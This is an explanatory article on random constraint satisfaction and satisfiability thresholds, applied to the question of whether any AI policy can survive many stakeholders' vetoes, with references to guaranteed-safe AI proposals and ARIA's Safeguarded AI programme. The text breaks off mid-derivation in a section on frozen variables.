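# Random constraint thresholds and the chance that any AI policy survives many vetoes

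## What does it mean for vetoes to leave no compliant AI policy?

An AI system that serves a hospital, a bank or a government answers to many parties at once. Some of their demands are vetoes, meaning conditions the system must meet however well it does in other respects. Each veto may be reasonable on its own, yet there may be no design that satisfies all of them. Finding such a design is a constraint satisfaction problem, which means finding values for variables that meet every constraint on a list. Computer scientists have long studied how the chance of a solution changes as randomly chosen constraints are added. For several kinds of constraint, a solution almost certainly exists until the list reaches a certain length, and soon after that it almost certainly does not.

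### Policies, vetoes and the safe set

A policy, in what follows, is a complete specification of how an AI system is to behave. It can be an item on a menu, a list of answers to yes/no questions, or a point in a space of adjustable settings. The safe set contains the policies that pass every veto, and a policy in it is compliant. If stakeholder 1 accepts the policies in a set $A_1$, stakeholder 2 those in $A_2$, and so on up to stakeholder $n$, the safe set is the intersection

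$$S = A_1 \cap A_2 \cap \dots \cap A_n.$$

Adding a stakeholder replaces the safe set $S$ with $S \cap A_{n+1}$, which is a subset of $S$. A new veto can therefore shrink the safe set or leave it unchanged. Only removing a veto or adding new policies to the menu can enlarge it.

Two stakeholders can be enough to leave no compliant policy. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, study AI deployments in which failing a single critical check blocks release. In their smallest example, a deployment divides its weight between two options, and each stakeholder insists that a different option get at least 60%. These demands total 120%, so no division meets both. Choo, Goldberg and Teh point out that proof that no policy complies is useful because it shows the designer should stop searching for a compromise and change the available options, for instance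 by adding a safer operating mode.

Unlike a veto, a preference can be traded off against something else. A hospital that prefers fewer errors may accept a few more if the system costs half as much. A designer who weights each preference and adds up the scores can always choose a policy, though sometimes a poor one, because any finite set of policies has a highest-scoring member. If the designer applies vetoes instead, they may rule out every policy in the set.

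Whether a demand is a preference or a veto often depends on where someone sets a threshold. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) model stakeholders' approval of an AI system as a set of minimum requirements. For example, some stakeholders will accept a filter for job applications only if it shows sufficiently low bias. A general wish for less bias is a preference, but it becomes a veto when a stakeholder rejects any deployment above a set level. Bachmann and colleagues suggest setting the level with procedures based on the median of what stakeholders want, which limits the influence of outliers but also takes the veto away from whoever wanted the strictest level. They consider choosing the measures and levels together, with fairness guarantees, an open problem.

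### Where the question arises in AI safety

The question matters most for proposals to check an AI system against an explicit list of requirements before letting it act. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a family of such proposals in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A guaranteed-safe system comes with a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable. A verifier then supplies a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't. They write that collective deliberation would ideally settle the risk criteria in the specification.

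One form they suggest for a specification is a conjunction of inequalities, each limiting the probability of reaching some state. A policy must satisfy every inequality to comply, so each one works as a veto. They add in a footnote that it should be possible to satisfy the specification completely, which would relieve the pressure on the system to keep optimising. For this they require only that the degree of satisfaction have a theoretical maximum, but each requirement can have a maximum without any policy reaching all of them at once.

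An earlier plan, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022), made joint satisfaction an explicit hypothesis. Dalrymple, writing as davidad, called it the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis. It supposes that there is a set of features, understandable to humans, that score any possible course of events at zero or below, and that humanity very probably survives if all the scores are near zero. It also supposes that bringing all the scores to zero together is feasible, with high probability and with technology within scientific reach. This second part amounts to saying that the safe set is not empty.

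There was reason for optimism because the features only had to rule out catastrophe, not capture all of human ethics, and davidad hoped that a formal notion of the boundaries between agents would supply them. For an initial period, the scores would also count only the difference made by the system's own actions. Weak requirements leave more room for a compliant policy, which is a reason to choose a short list, but stakeholders who write their own lists don't have to keep them short.

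In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an April 2023 explanation that davidad proofread, Kolly and Segerie expect the stakeholders' wishes to conflict most of the time and conclude that the parties will need to bargain. In the plan, software called a bargaining solver works out what each candidate policy is worth to each stakeholder. It then selects a policy that can't be improved for one stakeholder without making another worse off. The stakeholders then hold a review, and something like a weighted majority decides whether to deploy. Neither step gives any single stakeholder a veto. Kolly and Segerie criticize the plan for replacing a technical solution with a political bargain, and for leaving open who the stakeholders are and how much each should count.

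Bargaining depends on what people are willing to trade. When their demands are vetoes, they can choose only among policies in the safe set, so if that set is empty, they have no policy to agree on.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put public money into bargaining research. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that check and limit the risks of other AI systems. In the programme's October 2024 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), ARIA asked social scientists for voting mechanisms or quantitative bargaining solutions to handle "irreconcilable differences" in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances and preferences. It offered £3.4 million for two to six teams, and the programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, reports six teams.

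In *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0 of the programme's thesis, dated May 2026, Ammann judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. He explains that the agency cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and moved its £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and verification. The programme still seeks ways to aggregate preferences and strike bargains, and now includes cases where information about stakeholders' preferences and attitudes to risk is partial or uncertain, as Ammann says it is in real cases.

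Ammann's example of a specification is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. A system that does nothing meets every limit of this form, so a list containing only such limits can always be satisfied. Only a requirement that the system accomplish something can rule out doing nothing. Kolly and Segerie note that most of the desiderata in davidad's plan are prohibitions, like Ammann's limit, but that some state what the system should accomplish.

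### Three choices and four vetoes

In an invented example, a health-advice chatbot's designers must make three yes/no choices: whether it answers medical questions, whether it hands urgent cases to a nurse, and whether it keeps transcripts. This gives $2^3 = 8$ possible policies. Four stakeholders each hold one veto.

- The hospital: if the chatbot answers medical questions, it must hand urgent cases to a nurse.
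- The patients' group: it must answer medical questions or hand urgent cases to a nurse, since otherwise it helps nobody.
- The nurses' insurer: if it hands cases to a nurse, it must keep transcripts.
- The privacy advocate: it must not both hand cases over and keep transcripts, because staff could then read them.

| Answers medical questions | Hands urgent cases over | Keeps transcripts | Struck out by |
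|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | patients' group |
| no | no | yes | patients' group |
| no | yes | no | insurer |
| no | yes | yes | privacy advocate |
| yes | no | no | hospital |
| yes | no | yes | hospital |
| yes | yes | no | insurer |
| yes | yes | yes | privacy advocate |

The hospital's veto cuts the number of policies from eight to six, the patients' group's to four, the insurer's to two, and the privacy advocate's to none. Together, the hospital and the patients' group require a handover to a nurse, whichever way the first choice goes. Once there is a handover, the insurer requires transcripts and the privacy advocate forbids them. Any three of the four stakeholders can still be satisfied, because removing any one veto brings back two policies. The idle chatbot in the first row fails only because the patients' group requires it to be of some use.

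Each of these vetoes is a clause, the standard building block of the theory. A clause requires that at least one of $k$ listed conditions holds, and each condition, called a literal, says that a particular choice is "yes" or that it is "no". The hospital's if-then rule can be written as a clause with two literals: the chatbot does not answer medical questions, or it hands urgent cases over. A policy breaks a clause only if it fails every literal, so a clause with $k$ literals forbids exactly one combination of settings for the $k$ choices it mentions. This rules out a fraction $1/2^k$ of all policies, which here is a quarter. A clause with three literals would rule out one policy in eight, so it would take at least eight different ones to leave the chatbot's designers with no options.

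The clause density is the number of clauses divided by the number of yes/no choices. In the example, it is $4/3$. It measures how tightly the vetoes constrain the available choices, and it lets us compare a small system under a few rules with a large one under many.

### Covering every behaviour with small prohibitions

The safe set is the intersection of what stakeholders accept, so it is empty exactly when the union of what they forbid covers everything. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) uses the union form. Each stakeholder defines a set of unsafe behaviours, and a system is unsafe if its behaviour falls in any of them. Even if each set is small, their union can cover the whole space of behaviours, and adding a single stakeholder can make a previously safe system unsafe.

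Yao's argument is sound, and the chatbot is an example of it, but the argument shows only that vetoes can leave no compliant policy. Suppose each stakeholder forbids 1% of the policies. A hundred stakeholders rule out every policy if no two of them forbid the same one, but even a million leave 99% of the policies available if they all forbid the same 1%. Yao's argument is compatible with both cases and gives no rate for those in between.

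Yao gives figures for how rare safe policies are, but they don't show whether vetoes would leave none. One theorem concludes that the safe fraction is $1/N$, but only by assuming that exactly one of $N$ behaviours is safe. In a simulation of 50,000 randomly sampled linear policies, 0.372% fell below the chosen hazard limit, which still leaves 186 policies when a designer needs only one.

Limiting how many policies each group can veto can also guarantee that at least one remains. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should consent to when its members disagree, and let groups block options in proportion to their size. They rely on Hervé Moulin's 1981 result that a rule can guarantee a non-empty consented set only if no group can block a larger share of the options than its share of the voters. Under their version, one voter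 out of four can block an option alone only by disapproving of it and preferring more than three quarters of the menu to it. On the chatbot's menu of eight, that could only be the policy the voter likes least. The four stakeholders above each vetoed two policies, one more than this limit allows, and left none. The holder of a full veto may forbid any share of the policies, so we need other grounds for expecting a compliant one to remain.

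### What "random" stands for

Whether any policy survives depends on how much the vetoes overlap and where they fall. If the chatbot has 27 further yes/no choices, it has more than a billion possible policies, but the original four vetoes still eliminate every one. If four two-literal vetoes instead fall on eight separate choices, with the same number of possible policies, about 340 million survive.

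A designer who has to settle the menu before the demands arrive does not know which case will arise. Choo and colleagues require their methods to reach the right verdict whatever the stakeholders' hidden standards are, and they count how many accept-or-reject questions this takes in the worst case. The alternative is to assign a probability to each possible list of vetoes and ask how likely it is that the list leaves at least one compliant policy. In the best-studied model, random $k$-SAT, every clause has $k$ literals. The choices each clause mentions are picked at random, as is whether "yes" or "no" satisfies each literal. The model's theorems usually hold "with high probability", meaning that with the density held fixed, the chance of the stated outcome tends to one as the number of choices grows.

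The randomness in this model represents the designer's uncertainty about which vetoes people will cast. The privacy advocate has reasons for the veto, and anyone who knew them could have predicted it. A 90% chance that a compliant policy exists therefore describes what the designer knows, and it becomes either 0 or 100% once the actual vetoes are known. Treating clauses as stakeholders' vetoes is an interpretation of mathematics developed for logic and computing. The model also makes the strong assumption that a veto about transcripts is as likely to require them as to forbid them, though real rule sets may well lean one way.

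## How fast does the chance of a compliant policy fall when vetoes are independent?

In random $k$-SAT, policies that share most of their answers tend to pass or fail the same clauses. A simpler model drops that link. It has $M$ policies and $N$ stakeholders, and each stakeholder accepts each policy with probability $p$, independently of every other verdict. If the hospital rejects a policy, the designer learns nothing about whether the insurer will reject it or whether the hospital will reject other policies.

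*Random subcubes as a toy model for constraint satisfaction problems* (Zdeborová, 2007) describes a similar structure from information theory, Shannon's random code model, in which the solutions are single points spread uniformly at random. Treating the points as AI policies and the constraints as stakeholders is an interpretation, but it doesn't change the arithmetic.

### From one policy to the whole menu

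A given policy complies only if all $N$ stakeholders accept it, which has probability $p^N$. It fails with probability $1-p^N$. Since the policies are independent, all $M$ of them fail with probability $(1-p^N)^M$, and the chance that at least one complies is

$$1-(1-p^N)^M.$$

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for language models that make repeated attempts at a task. Each attempt corresponds to one policy. If the task has several parts, an attempt succeeds only when every part is right, just as a policy complies only when every stakeholder accepts it.

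The expected number of compliant policies is $Mp^N$, and each new stakeholder multiplies it by $p$. It reaches one when the number of stakeholders equals

$$N^*=\frac{\ln M}{\ln(1/p)}.$$

When $p^N$ is small, the chance that at least one policy complies is very close to $1-e^{-Mp^N}$, where $Mp^N$ is the expected number of compliant policies. At $N^*$ this chance is $1-1/e$, or about 63%. With fewer stakeholders, the expected number rises above one and the chance soon approaches 100%. Well beyond $N^*$, the chance roughly equals the expected number and shrinks with it.

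### Two rates of decline

Suppose the menu has 1,000 policies and each stakeholder accepts 90% of them on average. Then $N^*$ is about 66.

| Vetoes | Chance that a given policy complies | Expected number of compliant policies | Chance that at least one complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 900 | almost 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 122 | almost 100% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 14.8 | 99.99997% |
| 50 | 0.52% | 5.2 | 99.4% |
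| 65 | 0.11% | 1.06 | 65% |
| 80 | 0.022% | 0.22 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.0027% | 0.027 | 2.6% |

Each veto cuts a given policy's chance of complying by a tenth. The chance that at least one policy on the menu complies barely changes over the first 40 vetoes, even though they remove more than 98% of the policies. It then falls to 65% after 65 vetoes and 2.6% after 100.

The difference gives designers a reason to consult stakeholders before settling on a policy. If they build one system and then submit it to 40 such stakeholders, it has a 1.5% chance of approval, but while they can still choose among all 1,000 policies, they are almost certain to find one that everybody accepts.

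Experiments on instruction-following measure the first of these rates. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave ten language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writing tasks with up to ten instructions and coding tasks with up to six. The models followed individual instructions at fairly high rates, but the share of outputs that followed all of them fell steadily as the number of instructions grew. The researchers chose compatible instructions, so a compliant output always existed. The results therefore show how often a model follows every instruction in a single attempt, and a low rate is not evidence that the instructions conflict.

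The chance in the last column of the table falls fairly gradually. It drops below 99% at about 51 vetoes and below 1% at about 109. This range, over which the chance of a solution goes from near one to near zero, is the scaling window. Across it, the expected number of compliant policies falls from 4.6 to 0.01, which takes 58 vetoes at $p=0.9$, however large the menu is. If the menu had $10^{30}$ policies, $N^*$ would be about 656 and the window would run from 641 to 699. The decline would still take 58 vetoes, but it would look like a step on a graph that starts from zero vetoes.

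The chance of a compliant policy falls sooner and more steeply when stakeholders are stricter. If each stakeholder accepts half the policies, a menu of 1,000 has an $N^*$ of about 10. The chance that a compliant policy exists is then 99.96% with seven stakeholders, 62% with ten and 3% with fifteen.

### What a larger menu adds

Doubling the menu raises $N^*$ by $\ln 2/\ln(1/p)$, which is 6.6 vetoes at $p=0.9$. At $p=0.5$ the increase is exactly one, because a single new stakeholder who rejects half the policies cancels the doubling. Enlarging the menu from a thousand policies to a million raises $N^*$ only from 66 to 131 at $p=0.9$. Keeping the original thousand but persuading each stakeholder to reject 5% of the policies instead of 10% raises it slightly more, to 135.

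Real stakeholders would not all be equally strict. Gent, MacIntyre and colleagues (1996), in *The Constrainedness of Search*, give a version of the calculation that allows for this. If stakeholder $i$ accepts a share $p_i$ of the policies, the expected number of compliant ones reaches one when

$$\ln\frac{1}{p_1}+\ln\frac{1}{p_2}+\dots+\ln\frac{1}{p_N}=\ln M.$$

The menu sets the right-hand side, and each stakeholder's veto adds to the left. Gent and colleagues call the ratio of the left side to the right the constrainedness of a problem, and they expect problems to change from solvable to unsolvable when it is near one. The number of stakeholders is a poor guide to how many policies survive, because stricter stakeholders add much more to the left side. A stakeholder who accepts half the menu adds as much as 6.6 stakeholders who accept 90%. One who accepts only 1% adds as much as 44 of them,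 which is two thirds of the right-hand side for a menu of 1,000 policies.

When a policy consists of $n$ yes/no choices, the menu has $2^n$ items and

$$N^*=n\,\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1/p)}.$$

The number of policies grows exponentially with $n$, but the limit on vetoes grows only in proportion to $n$ because it depends on the logarithm of the number of policies. With twenty choices, there are 1,048,576 policies and the limit is about 132 vetoes at $p=0.9$ or 20 at $p=0.5$. With forty choices, there are about a trillion policies, but the limit only doubles. It therefore makes sense to measure vetoes per choice, as clause density does.

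In the formula, every new choice doubles the number of policies, even a choice that no stakeholder cares about. Such a choice only splits each policy into two copies that pass or fail together. For the 30-choice version of the health-advice chatbot, where each veto accepts three quarters of the policies, the formula gives an $N^*$ of 72, yet four vetoes picked to conflict ruled out every policy. Random clauses are spread more evenly, but each still depends on only a few choices, so policies don't pass or fail independently under them either.

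### The first-moment bound for clauses

It is still possible to count how many policies survive a random list of clauses on average. Since a clause with $k$ literals rules out $1/2^k$ of all policies, a given policy passes a random one with probability $1-2^{-k}$. If the list has $m$ independent clauses, the policy passes all of them with probability $(1-2^{-k})^m$. Adding this up over all $2^n$ policies gives the expected number of compliant ones,

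$$2^n(1-2^{-k})^m.$$

The result is exact even though the policies are not independent, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages whether or not the terms are related.

The expected number of compliant policies is also an upper bound on the chance that one exists. Lists that leave a compliant policy each add at least one to the total and the others add zero, so the average is at least the share of lists that leave any. This first-moment bound is Markov's inequality applied to a count. Gamarnik (2026), in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, uses it to show that the density at which half of all random lists become unsolvable can't exceed $2^k$. Achlioptas and Peres (2004), in *The Threshold for Random k-SAT is 2^k log 2*, trace the argument to work by Franco and Paull in the early 1980s.

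Setting the expected number equal to one gives the density

$$\frac{m}{n}=\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-2^{-k})},$$

which is the menu formula again with $p=1-2^{-k}$. For clauses with three literals it comes to $\ln 2/\ln(8/7)$, or about 5.19 clauses per choice. A system with 20 choices reaches it at about 104 clauses. The bound is almost useless at that point, since it only limits the chance to 98%, but it tightens quickly. With 120 clauses the chance of a compliant policy is at most 12%, and with 140 it is below 1%. In a very large system, any fixed density above 5.19 leaves a compliant policy with a chance close to zero.

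### Why the bound can overshoot

If the expected number of compliant policies is small, the chance that at least one exists is also small, but that chance can be small even when the expected number is large. For example, if one list in a thousand leaves 5,000 compliant policies and the others leave none, the expected number is five, but the chance is 0.1%.

Clauses produce this kind of lopsided average because similar policies share their luck. Achlioptas and Peres work out how strongly. If two policies agree on a fraction $\alpha$ of the choices, both pass a random clause with probability

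$$1-2^{1-k}+2^{-k}\alpha^k.$$

The last term comes from clauses that both policies fail, which can happen only when the policies agree on every choice the clause mentions. Two policies that agree on half the choices behave as if they were independent. If two policies differ in only one choice out of 20 and the first passes a three-literal clause, the second passes it with probability 98%, compared with 87.5% for an unrelated policy. If the first passes 100 clauses, the second passes them all with a probability of roughly one in eight, while an unrelated policy has less than two chances in a million.

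Each policy has 20 such neighbours, and if a policy complies, on average two or three of its neighbours do too. But the average number of compliant policies across all lists of 100 clauses is only 1.7. Since some lists leave whole groups of compliant policies, many others must leave none for the average to be that low.

Achlioptas and Peres identify a further source of bunching, which they call populism. In a random list, "yes" will by chance appear more often than "no" for some choices and less often for others. Policies that match the more frequent answer on each choice satisfy more literals and are more likely to pass. These policies also resemble one another, so compliant policies cluster together.

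Kirkpatrick, Gyorgyi and colleagues measured how far the first-moment figure overshoots in *The Statistical Mechanics of k-Satisfaction*, generating 10,000 random lists for each combination of size and density. According to their fitted curve, half of all lists of three-literal clauses for 20 choices are unsolvable at about 92 clauses, 12 fewer than the first-moment figure. The expected number of compliant policies at 92 clauses is still about five, so the solvable half of the lists must average about ten each.

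Vorobyev (2026) proved in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* that a large random list with 4.268 clauses per choice is almost certainly unsolvable. At this density, each choice added to the system increases the expected number of compliant policies by 13%, but the chance that any exists tends to zero as the system grows.

Smith and Dyer (1996), in *Locating the phase transition in binary constraint satisfaction problems*, found a more extreme case. Their problems had 30 choices with ten settings each, and 44 constraints that each ruled out some combinations of settings for two choices. When the constraints were strict enough that the expected number of solutions was one, only one problem in 1,000 was solvable, and it had 2,340 solutions. About half the problems had a solution when looser constraints raised the expected number to 95,500. The estimate worked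 well for smaller problems with eight choices and a constraint on every pair. Half of these were solvable when the expected number was close to one, and those had two solutions on average.

An expected number of 95,500 corresponds to a moderate error in the number of vetoes. With constraints of that strictness, the first-moment calculation would put the limit at 53 constraints, but half the problems were already unsolvable at 44. Gent and colleagues compared several kinds of problem and found that the change from solvable to unsolvable usually comes at between 75% and 100% of the first-moment figure. It came at 82% for three-literal clauses and at 96% for dividing a set of numbers into two groups with equal sums.

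Uneven difficulty can have the same effect on repeated attempts by a language model. Liu and colleagues gave eight models pairs of mathematics problems and counted an attempt as correct only if both answers were right. On average, a single attempt succeeded 8.2% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 8.2% chance of success, 32 attempts would solve about 94% of the pairs. The models solved 33.3%, even though seven of the eight had 128 attempts. Sampling settings differed between the two measurements, but the gap is large enough to suggest that successes were concentrated on the easier pairs.

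In some models with yes/no choices, the bound does not overshoot. One is the symmetric binary perceptron, a simple model of a neural network. Each constraint has its own random list of $n$ yes/no choices and accepts a policy if the number of matches is close enough to $n/2$. *Storage capacity in symmetric binary perceptrons* (Aubin, Perkins and Zdeborová, 2019) derived the limit of $n\ln 2/\ln(1/p)$ constraints from the expected count and showed, subject to a numerical assumption, that below it some policy satisfies every constraint with positive probability. *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron* (Abbe, Li and Sly, 2021) removed the assumption and proved that this probability tends to one. If each constraint accepts 68% of the policies, the limit is about 1.8 constraints per choice.

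The match is possible because compliant policies in this model don't bunch together. Agreeing with a majority doesn't make a policy more likely to comply, since too many matches are as bad as too few. Every constraint also depends on every choice, and Abbe and colleagues proved that changing a small fixed share of a typical compliant policy's answers makes it non-compliant. The formula is also exact in *Model RB*, another random constraint model, under conditions given in *Exact Phase Transitions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*.

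Symmetry alone does not guarantee that the first-moment formula is exact. Aubin and colleagues also reversed the constraint, so that a policy passes only if its number of matches is far enough from half. They could confirm the formula only when each constraint accepts more than about 41% of the policies. With stricter constraints their proof fails, and the formula again gives only an upper limit.

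## Where is the threshold when each veto rules out a combination of choices?

For random clauses, the first-moment bound gives only an upper limit on how many vetoes a system can have before no policy survives. The actual threshold depends on $k$, the number of literals in each clause.

With $k=1$, each veto is an unconditional demand about one choice, such as "keep transcripts". Two demands conflict only if they concern the same choice and ask for opposite answers. Among $m$ random demands on $n$ choices there are about $m^2/2$ pairs, and each pair conflicts with probability $1/(2n)$, so the chance that no pair conflicts is roughly $e^{-m^2/(4n)}$. With 100 choices, this chance is 90% at six or seven demands, 50% at 17 and 10% at 30. The number of demands at which it reaches 50% grows only with the square root of $n$. The decline never becomes a sharp threshold, because reaching 10% always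 takes between four and five times as many demands as reaching 90%.

For clauses with two or more literals, the limit is instead a clause density called the satisfiability threshold. A large random list almost certainly leaves a compliant policy below this density and almost certainly leaves none above it.

### Two literals and chains of implication

A clause with two literals is equivalent to two if-then rules, because if either literal fails, the other must hold. In the chatbot example, the rules from the hospital's and the patients' group's vetoes form a chain that leads from deciding against handovers to requiring them. The rules from the insurer's and the privacy advocate's vetoes form a chain that leads from deciding for handovers to forbidding them. A list of two-literal clauses is unsolvable exactly when, for some choice, "no" leads to "yes" and "yes" leads to "no".

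The length of a chain depends on the clause density, $m/n$. The $m$ clauses contain $2m$ literals, and $n$ choices offer $2n$ different ones, so each literal appears in $m/n$ clauses on average. Settling a choice makes one literal false, and every clause containing that literal then forces its other literal to be true. Each settled choice therefore forces $m/n$ further answers on average.

At a density $r$ below one, chains end after an average of $1/(1-r)$ answers, counting the first, which is two answers at a density of 0.5 and ten at 0.9. In a large system, a chain this short will almost never lead back to a contradiction of its own starting point. Above a density of one, some chains spread to a fixed share of all the choices, and contradictions become almost certain. Chvátal and Reed, and independently Goerdt, proved in 1992 that the threshold is exactly one clause per choice. Gamarnik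 credits Chvátal and Reed with also stating the satisfiability conjecture, that every longer clause length has a fixed threshold too.

The first-moment bound for two-literal clauses is 2.41 clauses per choice, more than twice the true threshold. With 100 choices and 100 clauses, the expected number of compliant policies is about $4\times10^{17}$, even though large systems start to have no compliant policy at this density.

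### Three literals

When each clause has three literals, settling one choice usually forces no others and only shortens some clauses to two literals. Chains of forced choices therefore no longer determine whether all the clauses can be satisfied, and nobody has proved the exact threshold. The best estimate comes from the cavity method, which physicists developed for disordered materials. *Threshold Values of Random K-SAT from the Cavity Method* (Mertens, Mézard and Zecchina, 2006) explains the method through warnings. A choice receives a warning from a clause when all the clause's other literals have failed, so only that choice can satisfy the clause. The method calculates how likely each warning is by treating the warnings that reach a choice as independent. This is plausible because, in a large random list, the network of clauses around any one choice looks like a tree, whose branches don't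 meet again nearby.

From these probabilities, Mertens and colleagues estimated how many separate groups of compliant policies exist at each density. They conjectured that the threshold is the density at which the logarithm of that number, divided by $n$, reaches zero. For three literals, this gives 4.26675 clauses per choice, with a numerical error of about 0.00015. The error covers only the computation, not the conjecture or their assumption that the warnings are independent.

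Proofs place the threshold in a range whose upper end is almost exactly the predicted value. Vorobyev traces how the upper bound fell from the first-moment figure of 5.19 to 4.506 in 2000 and 4.4898 in 2008, before the new proof brought it to 4.268. The lower bound has been 3.52 since the early 2000s, when researchers showed that simple algorithms usually find a solution below that density. If these figures applied directly to a system with 100 choices, the limit would be between 352 and 427 clauses.

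Vorobyev's proof uses the smallest number of clauses a policy can break. A list is solvable exactly when this number is zero, so the proof only has to show that it is positive at a density of 4.268. The number is hard to calculate directly because the clauses make the choices depend on one another. Vorobyev therefore compares the random list with a simpler system in which every constraint concerns a single choice.

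To turn a clause into such a constraint, the proof replaces its second and third literals with biased coin tosses. If both coins come up "false", the first literal must hold. Otherwise the constraint has no effect. The proof swaps clauses for these one-choice constraints a few at a time, with a fixed correction for each swap, and shows that the swaps can only err in one direction. That step depends on the inequality

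$$B^3-3BC^2+2C^3=(B-C)^2(B+2C)\ge 0.$$

Roughly, $B$ measures how often a random literal fails in every policy that breaks the fewest constraints, and $C$ comes from the biases of the coins. Both are at least zero, so their product can't be negative.

Once only one-choice constraints remain, a designer could settle each choice separately. A violation is unavoidable wherever some constraints on a choice demand "yes" and others demand "no", and the probability of this is easy to calculate. The result then depends on whether a finite sum is negative. Its two parts are about −0.761193 and +0.761182, so the sum is negative by about 0.00001, and the smallest number of broken clauses therefore grows in proportion to the number of choices. Large language models developed most of the argument under Vorobyev's direction, and the proof assistant Lean checked it, including the arithmetic.

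Because the margin is so thin, the guaranteed number of violations grows extremely slowly. The constants in the proof imply about one unavoidable violation for every 3.5 million choices. The result locates the threshold for very large systems but, as Vorobyev notes, doesn't give a useful estimate for small ones.

### Longer clauses and larger panels

Each additional literal halves the share of policies that a clause rules out, and for longer clauses it roughly doubles the threshold. For large $k$, the threshold approaches

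$$2^k\ln 2-\frac{1+\ln 2}{2}.$$

The first-moment figure approaches $2^k\ln 2-\frac{\ln 2}{2}$, which is only half a clause per choice above the threshold. A more selective count accounts for the difference. It includes only the compliant policies in which changing any single "no" to "yes" would break a clause. A solvable list always has at least one such policy, because a compliant policy with the most "yes" answers qualifies. The average count is therefore still an upper bound on the chance of a solution, and it is tighter because groups of similar policies inflate it less.

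*Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k* (Ding, Sly and Sun, 2014) traces this bound to work from 1998. A matching lower bound took much longer to prove. A series of papers starting in 2002 raised the proved lower bound from about half the true value to within a constant of it. *The asymptotic k-SAT threshold* (Coja-Oghlan and Panagiotou, 2013) then proved the formula, up to an error that vanishes as $k$ grows.

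The table compares the formula with the values that Mertens and colleagues predicted for clauses of three to ten literals. They solved the cavity equations numerically up to seven literals and used a series expansion for the rest. The last column gives each threshold as a number of stakeholders, assuming 100 choices and five random clauses per stakeholder.

| Literals per clause | First-moment figure | Threshold | Large-$k$ formula | Stakeholders at the threshold |
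|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.41 | 1 (proved) | 1.93 | 20 |
| 3 | 5.19 | 4.267 | 4.70 | 85 |
| 4 | 10.74 | 9.931 | 10.24 | 199 |
| 5 | 21.83 | 21.117 | 21.33 | 422 |
| 6 | 44.01 | 43.37 | 43.51 | 867 |
| 7 | 88.38 | 87.79 | 87.88 | 1,756 |
| 8 | 177.10 | 176.54 | 176.60 | 3,531 |
| 9 | 354.54 | 354.01 | 354.04 | 7,080 |
| 10 | 709.44 | 708.92 | 708.94 | 14,178 |

The formula is inaccurate for two literals and close from about five onwards. The first-moment figure also becomes more accurate as vetoes get longer, with the threshold at 82% of that figure for three literals and 97% for five. A designer whose stakeholders object only to long, specific combinations could use the first-moment figure with little loss of accuracy.

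Adding exceptions to vetoes could make room for more stakeholders. For instance, adding "unless the patient has opted out" to the insurer's two-literal veto would give it a third literal. If everyone on the panel accepted one exception of this kind, the same 100 choices could accommodate about 85 stakeholders instead of 20. This assumes that the exceptions concern choices picked at random, with "yes" and "no" equally likely. An exception that no other stakeholder would ever allow doesn't make room for more stakeholders, even though it adds a literal.

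At the other extreme, the threshold is as high as 14,178 stakeholders because a ten-literal veto is very mild. It forbids one combination of ten settings and permits the other 1,023.

### From a sharp step to a fixed threshold

The general theory of these thresholds developed over almost three decades. Two similar questions needed different proofs: whether the chance of a solution drops sharply at some density, and whether that density is the same for all large systems.

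Friedgut proved in 1999 that, for every $k$, the chance of a solution drops from near one to near zero within a band of densities that becomes negligibly narrow as the number of choices grows. But the theorem allows the centre of the band to depend on the number of choices. The theorem would still hold if the drop for three-literal clauses came at 4.0 clauses per choice in a system of one size, at 4.2 in a larger one, and at 4.0 again in one larger still.

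Ding and colleagues ruled out such drift for long clauses. They proved that for every $k$ above some constant $k_0$, the step settles at a fixed density, which is exactly the density the cavity method predicts. This strongly supports the method, but the theorem doesn't give a value for $k_0$, so it doesn't confirm any particular row of the table.

The shorter clause lengths followed in 2026, through work on the scaling window. Earlier work by Friedgut and Bourgain implied that the window is at most of order $n/\log\log n$ clauses. In August, *The Scaling Window of Random k-SAT* (Carenini, 2026) improved this bound to $n/\log n$, the first progress in more than 25 years. Abbe and Montanari had shown that a slightly narrower window, of order $n/(\log n)^{1+\delta}$ for some positive $\delta$, would prove that the threshold is fixed. Carenini noted that the new bound was just too wide for this.

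According to Zakharov (2026), in *Threshold existence for random NAE-k-SAT and random hypergraph 2-colourability*, a second paper by Carenini reduced the window to at most order $n^{1/2+1/k}$. This is far narrower than Abbe and Montanari required, so a fixed threshold exists for every $k\ge3$. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI published another proof, produced by an internal model. Vorobyev's October paper still describes the existence of a fixed threshold for three-literal clauses as open, but these two proofs have settled it. Neither gives the threshold's value, which for three literals is proven only to lie between 3.52 and 4.268.

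### How OpenAI's proof works

Gamarnik found OpenAI's manuscript short and readable line by line but thought it obscured its main ideas, and wrote an exposition for human readers. The proof adds random clauses one at a time and tracks how many are on the list at the last moment when a compliant policy still exists.

Its central concept is the frozen variable, a choice that has the same answer in every compliant policy. In the chatbot example, the vetoes of the hospital and the patients' group together freeze the handover to a nurse at "yes". A new clause can eliminate all the remaining policies only if every choice it mentions is frozen and every literal asks for the opposite of the frozen answer. When $f$ of the $n$ choices are frozen, a random clause does this with probability

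$$\left(\frac{f}{2n}\right)^k.$$

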